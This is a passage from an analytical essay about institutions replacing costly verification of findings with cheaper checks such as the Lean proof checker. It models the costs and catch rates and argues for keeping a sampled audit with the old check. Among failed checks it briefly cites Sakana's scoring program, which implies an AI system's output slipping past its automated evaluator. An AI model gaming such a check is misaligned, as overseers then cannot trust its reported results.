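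These cases are a biased sample. A list of current practices would leave out shortcuts that failed so badly that everyone abandoned them early, and shortcuts that are still secret.

### When a cheaper check replaces the old one

In 2026, the use of Lean, a proof checker, in place of expert reading spread among the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both made this switch before announcing their largest results. A rival under pressure therefore has an option besides an expensive check and no check.

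Suppose the old check costs 2 per finding and catches 80% of errors, while a new one costs 0.2 and catches 70%. With p at 10% and L at 40, the old check prevents an average loss of 3.2 per finding and the new one 2.8, for net gains of 1.2 and 2.6 over not checking. If a faster competitor then doubles the cost of any delay, the old check costs 4, which is more than it saves, while the new one costs 0.4 and still has a net gain of 2.4. Out of 1,000 findings, 20 wrong ones get past the old check, 30 get past the new one, and 100 get through if nobody checks.

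This outcome is tolerable only if the new check catches 70% of errors, including those made by the AI system that now produces the findings. Sakana's scoring program, the antibody tests of CureVac's vaccine and the Mark 14 torpedo's depth recorder all gave false reassurance. Lean is much more reliable, but only for checking the steps of a proof.

An institution can test its new check by still using the old one on a sample, as Jarred Sumner did when he reviewed part of Bun's new code himself. In the example, applying the old check to one finding in twenty adds 0.2 to the average cost, so the new arrangement is still much cheaper. But the sample is also the easiest part to cut. If it turns up no errors for a year, a manager may see it as a waste of money, and without it the institution may not notice when a new AI system starts making mistakes that the cheap check can't catch.
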